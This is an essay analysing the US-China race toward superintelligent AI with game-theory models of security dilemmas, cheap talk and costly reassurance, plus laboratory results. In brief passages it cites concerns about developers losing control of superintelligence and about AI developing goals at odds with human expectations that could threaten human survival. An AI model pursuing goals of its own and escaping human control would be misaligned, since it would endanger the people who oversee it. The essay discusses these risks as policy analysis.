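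On balance, the AI rivalry looks more like a deep security dilemma than a deadlock. Neither government has announced an aim of using AI to conquer or coerce the other, and both have made some concessions. The main doubt is about American talk of "dominance". If this means a lead large enough to feel safe, the United States is a defensive realist state with a demanding idea of safety. If it means a lasting ability to dictate to China, the aim is malign by Tang's standard, even if it arose from fear. Reassurance is therefore worth trying, provided neither side gives up anything whose loss would be fatal if it has misjudged the other.

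### If the winner takes everything

China and the United States could both benefit from AI in most respects. A Chinese cancer drug designed by AI would also cure Americans, and anyone can download Kimi K3. But their interests look irreconcilable once they believe that the first to build ASI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and stay ahead. The winner could then cancel any bargain to share the benefits, so even a state that would accept second place in an ordinary industry would have to come first in this one.

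In Tang's terms, this belief can create an illusory conflict between states that could reconcile their interests, but if the belief is true, the conflict is real. Which kind of rivalry the AI race is therefore depends partly on a technical fact that nobody knows.

The usual argument for the belief is that AI will speed up AI research, so a small lead will quickly become an enormous one. The political scientist James Fearon gives the best reason for doubt in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Fearon thinks that even a country with AGI could not safely disarm a nuclear rival. It could never rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Espionage might also keep any lead short. Less comfortingly, Rendall and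 colleagues mention a comparison between people guessing whether ASI could defeat a nuclear deterrent and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

The belief can do harm even if it is false. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is close to a disarming strike may attack first. Reassurance might change what that leader expects the rival to do with ASI, though it can't settle what ASI will be able to do.

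### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from the belief in a decisive advantage and argue that it is a reason not to race. If ASI could overpower any army, a rival might go to war to stop it, and a developer who lost control of it would be in mortal danger. Even a controlled ASI would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, which could end American democracy. The paper concludes that states are in a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. It gives each state these payoffs:

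| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, its expected payoff is 10*t* from holding back and *t* + 1 from racing. Holding back is better once *t* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 percent. With payoffs like these, even a weak signal could be enough to persuade the state to hold back.

The result depends on the assumption that states want above all to survive. Such a state gains little from winning a race that nobody else has entered, which is why a lone victory is worth 2 in the paper rather than, say, 15. This comes close to assuming that both states are benign. The result is a fair reply to Americans who say they must race purely in self-defence, the argument the paper criticises. It would not persuade a government that wanted supremacy for its own sake, or one that thought it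 could control ASI easily.

Another example in the paper makes cooperation look much harder. In it, the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if it does not, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about survival would build ASI unless it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent. It would therefore need 90 percent trust that China will hold back, rather than 11 percent. The example leaves out the dangers of war and of concentrated power at home. If these brought the total risk of building ASI to 40 percent, 60 percent trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that danger makes cooperation easier, but their 11 percent comes from payoffs chosen for illustration.

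### How danger changes the game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. They do not assume that the race is a stag hunt. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both countries' expected payoffs fall by *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

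A side that accelerates while its rival does not therefore gains an extra (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), minus *c*. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a coordination game.

Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and each country would lose 20 in a catastrophe. If only one country holds back, it has a 25 percent chance of winning. The other country can then expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, minus its expected loss from a catastrophe. That loss is 1 if both countries put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, and 3 if they put it at 15 percent.

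| Outcome for one country | 5 percent risk | 15 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 7 | 5 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |

At 5 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does, since 7 beats 6 if the rival holds back and 5 beats 3 if it races. Reassurance about the rival's plans doesn't help, because a country certain that its rival would hold back would still race to win. The game changes at exactly 10 percent. At 15 percent, 6 beats 5, so each country would rather hold back if the other does.

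Even then, a country needs some trust in its rival before it holds back, because if the rival races, the country faces the risk of catastrophe anyway and may as well try to win. With these payoffs, the trust required is 10 percent divided by the chance of catastrophe, so the two countries need less trust to stop the race when both think it is more dangerous. The trust required is two thirds at a risk of 15 percent, one half at 20 percent and one fifth at 50 percent.

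The type of game also depends on the value of second place. If that value rises from 2 to 8, the game becomes a stag hunt at any risk above 2.5 percent, so two countries that see a 5 percent risk are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Believing that the winner takes everything can therefore create a prisoner's dilemma even between countries that agree on the size of the risk.

In the model, both countries see the same risk. If the United States instead puts the risk at 5 percent and China puts it at 15, the United States races whatever China does. China would hold back if the United States did too, but it expects the Americans to race, so it races as well. No Chinese promise can change this, but evidence that persuaded the United States of the danger could.

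Abraham and colleagues note that the result would also change if a country did better by coming second and copying, or if reckless development caused small accidents and a public backlash that slowed it down. The model also assumes that one country racing is as dangerous as two. If a second racer added to the danger, a country would have some reason to hold back even if its rival did not.

In a longer version, the countries keep investing until AGI arrives, and they earn something from lesser AI systems in the meantime. In the 5 percent case, where racing alone gains 1, suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round. Restraint can then last if holding back earns at least 0.25 more per round from those lesser systems. If the chance is 80 percent, holding back has to earn at least 4 more per round. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant may therefore fail as AGI gets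 close.

### When a moratorium pays

Critics of a ban on ASI say that each country would always have a reason to break it. Some point to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, which involve investing more than $53 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a pause would serve a country's own interests. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. *W* runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A country that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control.

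Suppose the two countries are level, the winner takes everything, and there is modest uncertainty about who would win. By the paper's formulas, a joint pause becomes stable once *C* reaches about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A country will pause while its rival races only when *C* is about 8.9 or more. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the countries are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls the world of Trust, and reassurance can help. Below 1.6 both race, and above 8.9 both pause without needing promises. If *W* falls to 0.7, a joint pause becomes stable at a *C* of 0.8.

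If *C* is 2, two level countries are in the stag hunt, but a lead changes their incentives. A country far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning an even contest pauses whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races, because the leader's pause is its best chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion. A promise from the leader to pause would not help, because the laggard already expects a pause. But if *W* fell to 0.65, so that a safe defeat was worth 0.35 rather than nothing, the laggard would pause too. Washington might therefore achieve more by reassuring Beijing about what it would do with a victory than by promising to slow down.

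This result depends on allowing catastrophe to be worse than defeat, and on the assumed 15 percent risk. The model's "pause" is also temporary and ends with someone winning safely, which makes it more attractive than giving up ASI altogether. Politics could also overturn the result. Roussel and colleagues note that an American party facing an election every four years may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest.

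In practice, leaders' estimates of *C* are what matter. Roussel and colleagues think these estimates are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. More recent evidence comes from China, where Qiushi warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though the journal did not call for slowing down.

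In all three models, each country knows the other's payoffs. Real governments have to guess how dangerous their rivals think AI is. In the RAND example, a country that puts the risk at 15 percent has the payoffs of a benign type, and one that puts it at 5 percent has those of a hostile type, even if neither wishes the other harm. A government that wants to reassure its rival about AI may therefore need to show both that it is peaceful and that it fears the technology.

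### Do companies have a security dilemma?

The RAND model assumes that governments decide how fast their companies go, but the companies are also racing each other. In 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Miles Brundage writes in the RAND and Perry World House collection that fierce competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety.

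Rivalry between AI companies resembles a security dilemma, because a company that would rather be careful may hurry for fear of the others. By Tang's definition it isn't one, since companies in the same country have a government above them and so are not under anarchy. Zhou describes the American government discussing a transfer of about 5 percent of leading AI companies' shares to a vehicle of its choosing, while the Pentagon listed Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk". No state can do anything similar to China. Tang's condition on intentions also fits awkwardly, because companies openly mean to take each other's customers and nobody considers this malign.

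A government can change which game companies are in by fining those that race. Suppose two American companies face the 5 percent payoffs in the table above. A fine of 1.5 cuts the reward for racing alone from 7 to 5.5, which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. With a fine of 3, racing yields 4 if the other company holds back and 2 if it also races, while restraint yields 6 and 3, so each company does better to hold back whether or not it trusts its rival.

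If a government chooses not to act, the companies can rely only on each other's promises. Reassurance between them could help until there is a law. But in a prisoner's dilemma even a sincere agreement would not hold, and a company that slowed down would still need to know that the others had slowed down too.

American rules also bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not Alibaba or DeepSeek, so American companies can argue that regulation would hand the race to China. This argument is stronger the more Washington fears what China would do with a lead. Reassurance from Beijing could therefore slow the race between American companies by making Washington more willing to regulate them.

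## Whether words alone can calm an arms race

The easiest way for Beijing to reassure Washington would be to say it doesn't intend to race. But a government that did intend to race would say the same, because it gains if its rival holds back. As the economist Sandeep Baliga puts it in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), "you have huge incentives to bluff, pretend you're nice".

A benign state that has decided to arm out of fear also has this incentive to promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann therefore concluded that an agreement to hold back gives neither player any information about what the other will do. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, contrasts this with Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's reply that a promise can be credible if making it gives the sender a reason to keep it. A benign player who expects the other to believe its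 promise and hold back does best to hold back too, but a hostile player has no such reason. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested Aumann's conjecture in the laboratory. According to Khan, players coordinated when the sender chose a message before choosing an action, and failed to coordinate without messages.

Governments have a harder problem, because they don't know each other's payoffs.

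### How a few hawks make everyone arm

Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) turns this into a model of two governments that decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon.

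If neither government builds, each gets 0. A government that builds bears a burden, which may be financial, political or moral, and only that government knows how large it is. If only one builds, it also gains something, while the other suffers a loss.

Suppose the loss is 10, the gain from building alone is 0.4, and a government's cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. The 5 percent of governments whose cost is below 0.4 build even if they are certain that their rival won't. These governments are committed hawks, which is another name for the hostile type.

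In the simple stag hunt, such a small risk would hardly matter, since trust of 95 percent is well above the threshold of one half. But here benign governments differ in how readily they arm. A government whose cost of building is 0.8 expects to lose 0.5 if it holds back, because it has a 5 percent chance of losing 10, but only 0.42 if it builds. So it builds, as does every other government with a cost below 0.88, and the share that builds rises to 11 percent. That frightens governments with slightly higher costs, so the share rises to 18 percent, then 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100.

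Jervis thought that such spirals arise partly because governments do not understand them, but in this model every government understands the spiral perfectly and arms because of it.

Fear does not always spread this far. Baliga and Sjöström show that it reaches every government, however rare the hawks are, if the distribution of costs meets a "multiplier condition". For any cost, the share of governments at or below it, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least as large as that cost. In the example, half of governments have costs of 4 or less and the loss is 10, so the product is 5 and the condition holds at a cost of 4. If only a tenth of governments had costs that low, the product would be 1, and fear could stop spreading before it reached the more reluctant governments.

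The contagion also requires each side to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew that one government's cost was 3, that government could safely hold back, because there would be only a one-in-twenty chance that its rival was a hawk. The rival would know this and could hold back too, unless it was a hawk.

### How an exchange of messages can stop the fear

Now suppose that both governments publicly say either "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the governments that arm readily will not all say Hawk while the others say Dove. A hawkish message would alarm the rival, so the most aggressive governments would rather pass themselves off as doves.

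Talk does work in a stranger arrangement, where the most aggressive and the most peaceful governments say Dove and a narrow band between them says Hawk. If both rivals say Hawk, neither builds. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both build. If both say Dove, the peaceful governments hold back and the aggressive ones build.

With the numbers above, the paper's formulas put governments with costs between about 1.5 and 2.9 in the band that says Hawk. Each government chooses among three strategies, with these expected payoffs:

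| Cost of building | Say Hawk | Say Dove, then build | Say Dove, then hold back if the rival says Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.83 | −0.74 | −2.07 |
| 2 | −1.66 | −1.74 | −2.24 |
| 6 | −4.99 | −5.74 | −2.91 |

The government with a cost of 1 does best to lie, because it wants to build and saying Dove gives it the best chance of an unarmed rival. The government with a cost of 6 does best to say Dove and mean it. The one with a cost of 2 mainly wants to do whatever its rival does, and saying Hawk guarantees this. It usually ends up in an arms race, but it is never unarmed against an armed rival.

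The messages work because they separate out the governments with middling costs, through which fear would have spread. When both governments say Dove, each sees a 23 percent chance that its rival will build. That would frighten governments with costs up to 2.6 into building. But those with costs between 1.5 and 2.6 have already said Hawk, and those below 1.5 were going to build anyway, so the risk doesn't lead any more governments to build.

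Without talk, everybody builds. With it, the result depends on how rare the hawks are:

| Committed hawks | Neither builds | Only one builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 0.1 percent | 86% | 10% | 4% |

Some sincere doves still end up unarmed against a rival that lied and armed. Baliga and Sjöström show that any talk that sometimes prevents an arms race must carry this risk, because a committed hawk will never reveal that it is one.

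The result shows only that talk can calm a race. Both governments could also ignore all messages and build as before. The model gives no reason to expect talk to help in a prisoner's dilemma, which two governments are likely to face if striking first brings a large advantage. Nor does it give reason to expect talk to prevent false alarms, where the danger comes from a faulty warning system rather than doubt about the other side's preferences.

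Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all three strategies. Britain was a sincere dove in 1912, when Winston Churchill proposed a pause in battleship building. Germany took a hawkish line, and the race went on. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. Their hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. Reagan fits the model less well, because in the model a hawkish message leads to restraint only if the rival sends one too, and Gorbachev sounded much friendlier.

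Khan tested the model on 160 people, who each played once against an anonymous partner. In half of the sessions, partners could write freely to each other before choosing. Fewer people chose the aggressive option when they could talk, even with payoffs for which the theory predicts that everyone arms if they can't. The contagion itself was harder to see, since without messages only four more people chose the aggressive option when the multiplier condition held than when it didn't. People who write freely can also make promises and jokes, so the experiment is stronger evidence for talk in general than for this particular pattern of Hawks and Doves.

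### When both sides doubt the same fact

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, get the opposite result by changing what the governments are unsure about. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a government's cost of arming applies only to that government and reveals nothing about its rival's. Acharya and Ramsay's governments are instead unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence, which affects them both. If it favours attack, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it favours defence, they are in a stag hunt.

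Suppose each government makes a good but imperfect estimate of how far the technology favours defence, and expresses it as a score, where a positive score means that defence has the advantage. Each government knows that its rival's score is within one point of its own, and considers every score in that range equally likely. Suppose also that a government holds back only if it is at least 75 percent confident that its rival will too.

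A government with a score below −1 is certain that attack has the advantage, so it arms. One with a score of −0.6 is less sure, but it sees a 30 percent chance that its rival's score is below −1. It is therefore at most 70 percent confident that its rival won't arm, so it arms too. So does every government below −0.5. A government at −0.1 then arms because it sees a 30 percent chance that its rival is below −0.5. The score below which governments arm keeps rising by half a point, without limit. Even a government with a score of 10 arms, although it is certain that defence has the advantage and certain that its rival is certain of it.

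Real leaders do not reason through twenty steps of this kind, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the reasoning as "a metaphor for the deep fears, suspicions, and doubts that leaders have". Their result holds only if restraint is the riskier choice. If a government needed only 40 percent confidence in its rival, the boundary would stop rising and the two could cooperate.

Talk does not help here because the messages unravel in the same way. There is a lowest score at which a government would hold back after hearing an encouraging message. A rival with a slightly lower score intends to arm, but sends the same message to get the other side to hold back. The borderline government knows this, so it arms too. Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk fails when only one side speaks and has a finite number of messages to choose from. They also prove that it fails when both sides speak, if each has only two messages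 and mutual restraint is only slightly better than exploiting the other side. They do not know whether a fuller conversation could succeed, but they suspect that costly signals often would.

The two models therefore differ in whether the doubt concerns each side's private costs or a fact they share. When the costs are private, governments have different reasons to talk. A fairly tough government wants certainty about what its rival will do, while a peaceful one mainly wants an unarmed rival, and this difference makes their messages informative. The governments in Acharya and Ramsay's model do not differ in this way.

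Real crises involve both kinds of doubt. Acharya and Ramsay think their model suits the origins of the First World War, when leaders were unsure what the new military technology could do, but not those of the Second, when they were unsure about Germany. Baliga and Sjöström also use the arms race before 1914 as an example of mutual distrust. But they concede that their hopeful result would not apply if leaders believed that attacking first gave a large advantage, as many did in 1914.

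Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, is more optimistic about diplomacy. In Trager's model, a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but it can also find new allies, build arms or strike first. Words alone can change what adversaries in this model believe about each other's intentions.

### How a third voice inflames a rivalry

So far, only the two governments have sent messages. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), add a faction in country A that can only send a public message. A hawkish faction wants A to arm and B to hold back. Everyone knows what the faction wants, but the faction also knows its own leader's inclinations, which B doesn't.

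If A's leader is going to arm anyway, a provocation only makes B more likely to arm, so the faction keeps quiet. It also keeps quiet if the leader is too dovish to respond. It provokes B only when the leader would hold back if left alone but arm if frightened. B understands this, so when it hears a provocation, it expects A to arm, and arms itself unless it is a committed dove. A's leader expects this reaction and arms too.

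Suppose the loss from being caught unarmed is 10, the gain from arming alone is 2, and costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. One leader in six would then always arm, and one in six never would. The paper's equations give these chances of arming:

| | A arms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| No faction exists | 50% | 50% |
| The faction stays silent | 68% | 62% |
| The faction provokes | 100% | 83% |

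The faction provokes only about 14 percent of the time, but its silence also does harm. If it says nothing, B learns that A's leader is not one of the waverers, who would all have held back if the faction had not existed. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story whose failure to bark was a clue. Both countries are worse off whether the faction provokes or stays silent. Even A's most hawkish leaders are worse off, because they too would prefer an unarmed rival.

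One example is Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI. Militants it sponsored attacked India's parliament in December 2001, while Pakistan's president was trying to suppress militant groups at home. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. According to Kellogg Insight, there was no such terrorism before Pakistan's army attacked at Kargil in 1999. The army was about to do what the ISI wanted anyway.

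Both leaders would gain by agreeing to ignore a provocation, but each would propose such an agreement whether or not he meant to keep it. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak at home. The faction behind a provocation has even more power if the other side mistakes it for the government. In January 1965, the US Navy sent patrols into the Tonkin Gulf to provoke a North Vietnamese attack, and Hanoi probably could not tell whether top officials in Washington had approved the patrols.

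Laboratory evidence for the model is mixed. Khan found that a third party's recommendations had no statistically significant effect on how often people chose the aggressive option. In Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, hawkish messages did make people more hawkish, but dovish messages also made them more dovish, and the sender's incentives hardly mattered. Participants seem to have treated the message as a suggestion about what to coordinate on, which is simpler than the model's reasoning and more encouraging for peacemakers.

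### When fear breeds retreat

In all the cases above, a government becomes more likely to arm if it expects its rival to arm. The reverse happens if a government gains more by exploiting an unarmed rival than it loses by being caught unarmed. An opportunistic government then arms against a rival it expects to be weak and backs down from one it expects to be tough.

A hawkish faction has no influence in this case. It wants to scare B into backing down and would say whatever achieved this, whatever its own leader was like, so B learns nothing from it. A pacifist faction can have influence by holding a peace rally, which shows that A's leader will back down. This makes B bolder, which gives the leader a reason to back down. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed disarming unilaterally. Because the rally makes A more dovish and B more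 hawkish, they can't say whether it makes peace more likely. Kellogg Insight quotes Baliga as saying that "dovish extremist action cannot work", but in the model this is true only where fear leads to aggression.

The same two economists later worked out when each case arises, in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2020). Fear leads to aggression if each side would lose little in a conflict and moving first brings a large advantage, and otherwise it leads to retreat.

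This test is inconclusive for an AI race. A decisive strategic advantage would be a huge first-mover advantage, but a war between nuclear powers to prevent it would be devastating.

### What AI rivals would need

As the RAND example showed, a government with peaceful aims can still be a committed hawk in an AI race if it thinks the technology is fairly safe. Friendly statements between Washington and Beijing are therefore unlikely to achieve much until each thinks the other is probably afraid of the technology.

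Some of the two governments' doubts concern private information, such as how much a president would suffer politically for agreeing to a pause. But both governments are also unsure about facts of the technology itself, such as the size of the winner's advantage and the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. These doubts are closer to the ones in Acharya and Ramsay's model, where assurances achieve nothing and even excellent private estimates do not help. Evidence might help more if both governments received it together, so that each knew what the other had seen.

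Messages also have to come from the people who make the decisions. Baliga and Sjöström treat each nation as a single actor, but presidents, legislators, generals and company heads all make statements about AI and China. Amodei can say what Anthropic will do, so his promises to other developers are worth more than his remarks about what America should do. A Chinese official who reads those remarks has to work out whether they are policy, lobbying or personal opinion. Hegseth runs the department that buys the weapons, so his talk of "dominance" is harder to dismiss.

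Only the two rivals need to hear the calming messages, so a private line between governments would be enough, perhaps one set up for reporting AI incidents. A leader could use it to answer a provocation calmly without looking weak at home. But the leader would have the same incentive to bluff, and everyone would still hear the provocateur. Private talk is less useful between AI companies because there are more than two of them, and privately promising one rival to slow down doesn't reassure the others.

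## How a risky cooperative step can show good intentions

A hostile government can easily copy a benign one's words, but copying its restraint means giving up a chance to gain. Kydd built a model of reassurance on this difference. Two players deal with each other twice, first over a smaller matter and then over the one they care about most. Cooperating in the first round lets benign players recognise each other if the smaller matter is important enough that a hostile player won't fake cooperation, and safe enough that a benign player will risk cooperating.

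### A smaller game before the main one

The players choose at the same time in the first round, see what the other did, and then choose again in the main round. In both rounds, benign players have the stag-hunt payoffs (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for exploiting the other, 0 if both defect and −1 for cooperating alone). Hostile players have the same payoffs, except that they get 2 for exploiting the other and 1 for mutual cooperation. In the first round, a weight, *a*, multiplies every payoff. If *a* is 0.5, the first round matters half as much as the main one, and a player who cooperates alone loses 0.5.

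Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. If the main round were the only one, even benign players would defect, because they need trust above one half. Suppose also that both treat cooperation in the first round as proof of a benign type and defection as proof of a hostile one. Two benign players who have both cooperated then cooperate again, and a benign player who has seen a defection defects. A hostile player always defects in the main round. Over the two rounds together, each type can expect the following:

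| Weight of first round | Benign, cooperates first | Benign, defects first | Hostile, cooperates first | Hostile, defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

At a weight of 1, benign players do better to cooperate first and hostile players do better to defect, so each player can correctly infer the other's intentions from its first move. A benign player meets another benign player one time in three and earns 2 in each round. Two times in three, it meets a hostile player, loses 1 in the first round, and then protects itself in the main round. Its payoff over the two rounds averages 0.67, twice what it would get by defecting first.

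At a weight of 0.4, a hostile player does better by cooperating first and betraying its partner later. At a weight of 3, the first round is so important that benign players defect too.

### Where the two limits come from

A hostile player loses exactly *a* by cooperating in the first round, whatever the other player does. It gets *a* instead of 2*a* if the other cooperates, and −*a* instead of 0 if the other defects. But cooperating may fool a benign player into cooperating in the main round, which would gain the hostile player 2. The other player is benign with probability *t*, so the deception gains 2*t* on average. The hostile player therefore stops faking good intentions once *a* is greater than 2*t*.

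A benign player also has 2*t* to gain, because with probability *t* it has found a partner for the main round and will get 2 there. But it loses less on average by cooperating in the first round. Both types lose *a* if the other player defects, but a benign player gains *a* if the other cooperates, because it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player. Its average loss is *a*(1 − *t*) − *at*, or *a*(1 − 2*t*). When trust is below one half, a benign player will cooperate if this loss is less than 2*t*, that is, if *a* is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

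The benign players therefore identify themselves when *a* lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Game theorists call this a separating outcome, because the two types act differently. If there is any trust, 1 − 2*t* is less than 1, so the upper limit is above the lower one. This is the basis for Kydd's claim, which Yoder and Haynes quote from his 2005 book, that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". If trust is zero, both limits are zero and no first step can help.

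| Trust | First round must matter more than | And less than |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

As trust falls, the right first step gets smaller, and the margin for error shrinks much faster. The largest workable step is three times the size of the smallest when trust is one third, but only 25 percent larger when trust is 10 percent.

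Players who trust each other more need a bigger first step, because a hostile player expects to gain more from deception when its target is probably benign, so only a larger sacrifice will deter it. When trust reaches one half, the upper limit on the size of this step disappears, because a benign player would then find cooperating in the first round worthwhile in itself.

If trust is low and the first round matters too little, hostile players in the model fake cooperation some of the time, and benign players respond by cooperating some of the time in the main round. If all hostile players faked it, cooperation would prove nothing, so benign players would defect in the main round and the fakers would have lost *a* for no benefit. If none did, any one that tried would be believed. If trust is above one half and the first round matters less than 2*t*, everyone cooperates at first and hostile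 players wait until the main round to defect.

The model also has an outcome in which everyone defects in both rounds. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for benign players who trust each other enough to do better. Like the hopeful results about cheap talk, his result therefore shows that reassurance can work but doesn't guarantee that the players will try it.

### Neither too cheap nor too risky

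Offensive realists doubt that a step of the right size exists in practice. They argue that frightened states won't risk a step large enough to show good intentions, and that a step safe enough for frightened states to take is also safe enough for aggressors. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem".

Rosato applies the argument to arms cuts in a 2015 International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. He writes that significant cuts may leave a great power vulnerable and that great powers have rarely made them. He doubts that buying defensive weapons works any better, because a great power needs a mix of weapons for its many missions. He also notes that a peaceful state may try to look aggressive to deter predators. If so, a rival that refuses to make a cooperative gesture isn't necessarily hostile.

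Kydd's model partly answers Rosato's objection. A state that can't risk a deep cut can make a shallower one, which can still be informative because the smallest informative cut shrinks as trust falls. Rosato's claim that no suitable step exists would hold only if a benign state lost at least as much by cooperating as a hostile one. That never happens in the model, because both lose the same amount if the other side cheats, but only the hostile state also gives up a gain if the other side cooperates.

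But even when a suitable step exists, governments may not be able to identify it. Suppose two governments know only that trust between them is somewhere from 10 to 15 percent. At 10 percent, the first round has to matter between 0.20 and 0.25 times as much as the main one. At 15 percent, the range is 0.30 to 0.43. These ranges don't overlap, so no single step is right for both levels of trust. A step of 0.27, for example, would be too risky at 10 percent and too easy to fake at 15 percent.

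The range also shrinks if betrayal is more harmful. Suppose trust is one third, and a side that cooperates alone loses 9 in the main round instead of 1, and 9 times *a* in the first. The range then runs from about 0.105 to 0.118, instead of from 0.67 to 2. A suitable step still exists, as Kydd says, but a government would have to judge the importance of a concession to within about a tenth. Governments can't measure concessions that finely, and two governments may value the same concession differently. On this point, the offensive realists have the stronger argument when the stakes are very high and trust is low.

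In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) also find a middle band of signal costs, using a different model in which each generation passes on a private and unreliable memory of its last encounter with the other side. When the cost falls in this band, leaders with ordinary motives sometimes send a costly reassurance, though only after an alarming experience. Such messages can prevent an unnecessary war, but they can also entrench a stalemate once violence has begun.

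A state might avoid the problem by choosing a step that its rival can't exploit. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, that domestic policies are often better than arms cuts for this reason. Freeing political prisoners, for example, doesn't make a country easier to invade. In terms of Kydd's model, if a benign government gains from a reform whatever its rival does, and a hostile one loses from it, there is no upper limit on how large the reform can be. But a domestic reform is weaker evidence about foreign policy than a cut in tanks, since a government can treat its own citizens well and still want its neighbour's territory.

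### What happened in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University in Indiana. Their 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer randomly paired two people and made each benign or hostile. Each knew their own type and the probability that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The main round paid a dollar, 67 cents, 33 cents or nothing, which preserves the spacing of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The first round had a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2.

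After the first round, each player saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right. They also said how confident they were, from 50 to 100 percent, before playing the main round. The players could not talk, so the first move was their only way of communicating.

The two limits derived above match the researchers' predictions for all 18 combinations of trust and weight. At a trust of one third, the limits are weights of 0.67 and 2, and the researchers predict separation at 0.8 and 1. They class a weight of 2 as a case where everyone defects, although it is exactly at the upper limit, where a benign player is indifferent. At a trust of one half, separation begins at a weight of 1, where a hostile player is indifferent, and the researchers predict it at 1 and 2. At a trust of two thirds, separation begins at 1.33, so they predict it only at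 2.

The researchers chose these numbers to favour cooperation, reasoning that a theory that fails under easy conditions is unlikely to explain behaviour under hard ones. The model predicts that benign players will cooperate first in 17 of the 18 combinations. In 14 of them, it predicts that every pair of benign players will also cooperate in the main round.

The players' behaviour followed the pattern of the model. Benign players cooperated in the first round at about the same rate when its weight was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and less often above that. Hostile players became much less cooperative once the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.4. As a result, benign players sent less than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at the lowest weight and nearly 85 percent at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, half of all players were benign, so cooperation at the lowest weight was very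 weak evidence that a player was benign. Players' trust rose more after a partner had cooperated at a higher weight. Benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the main round when the first round had a moderate weight.

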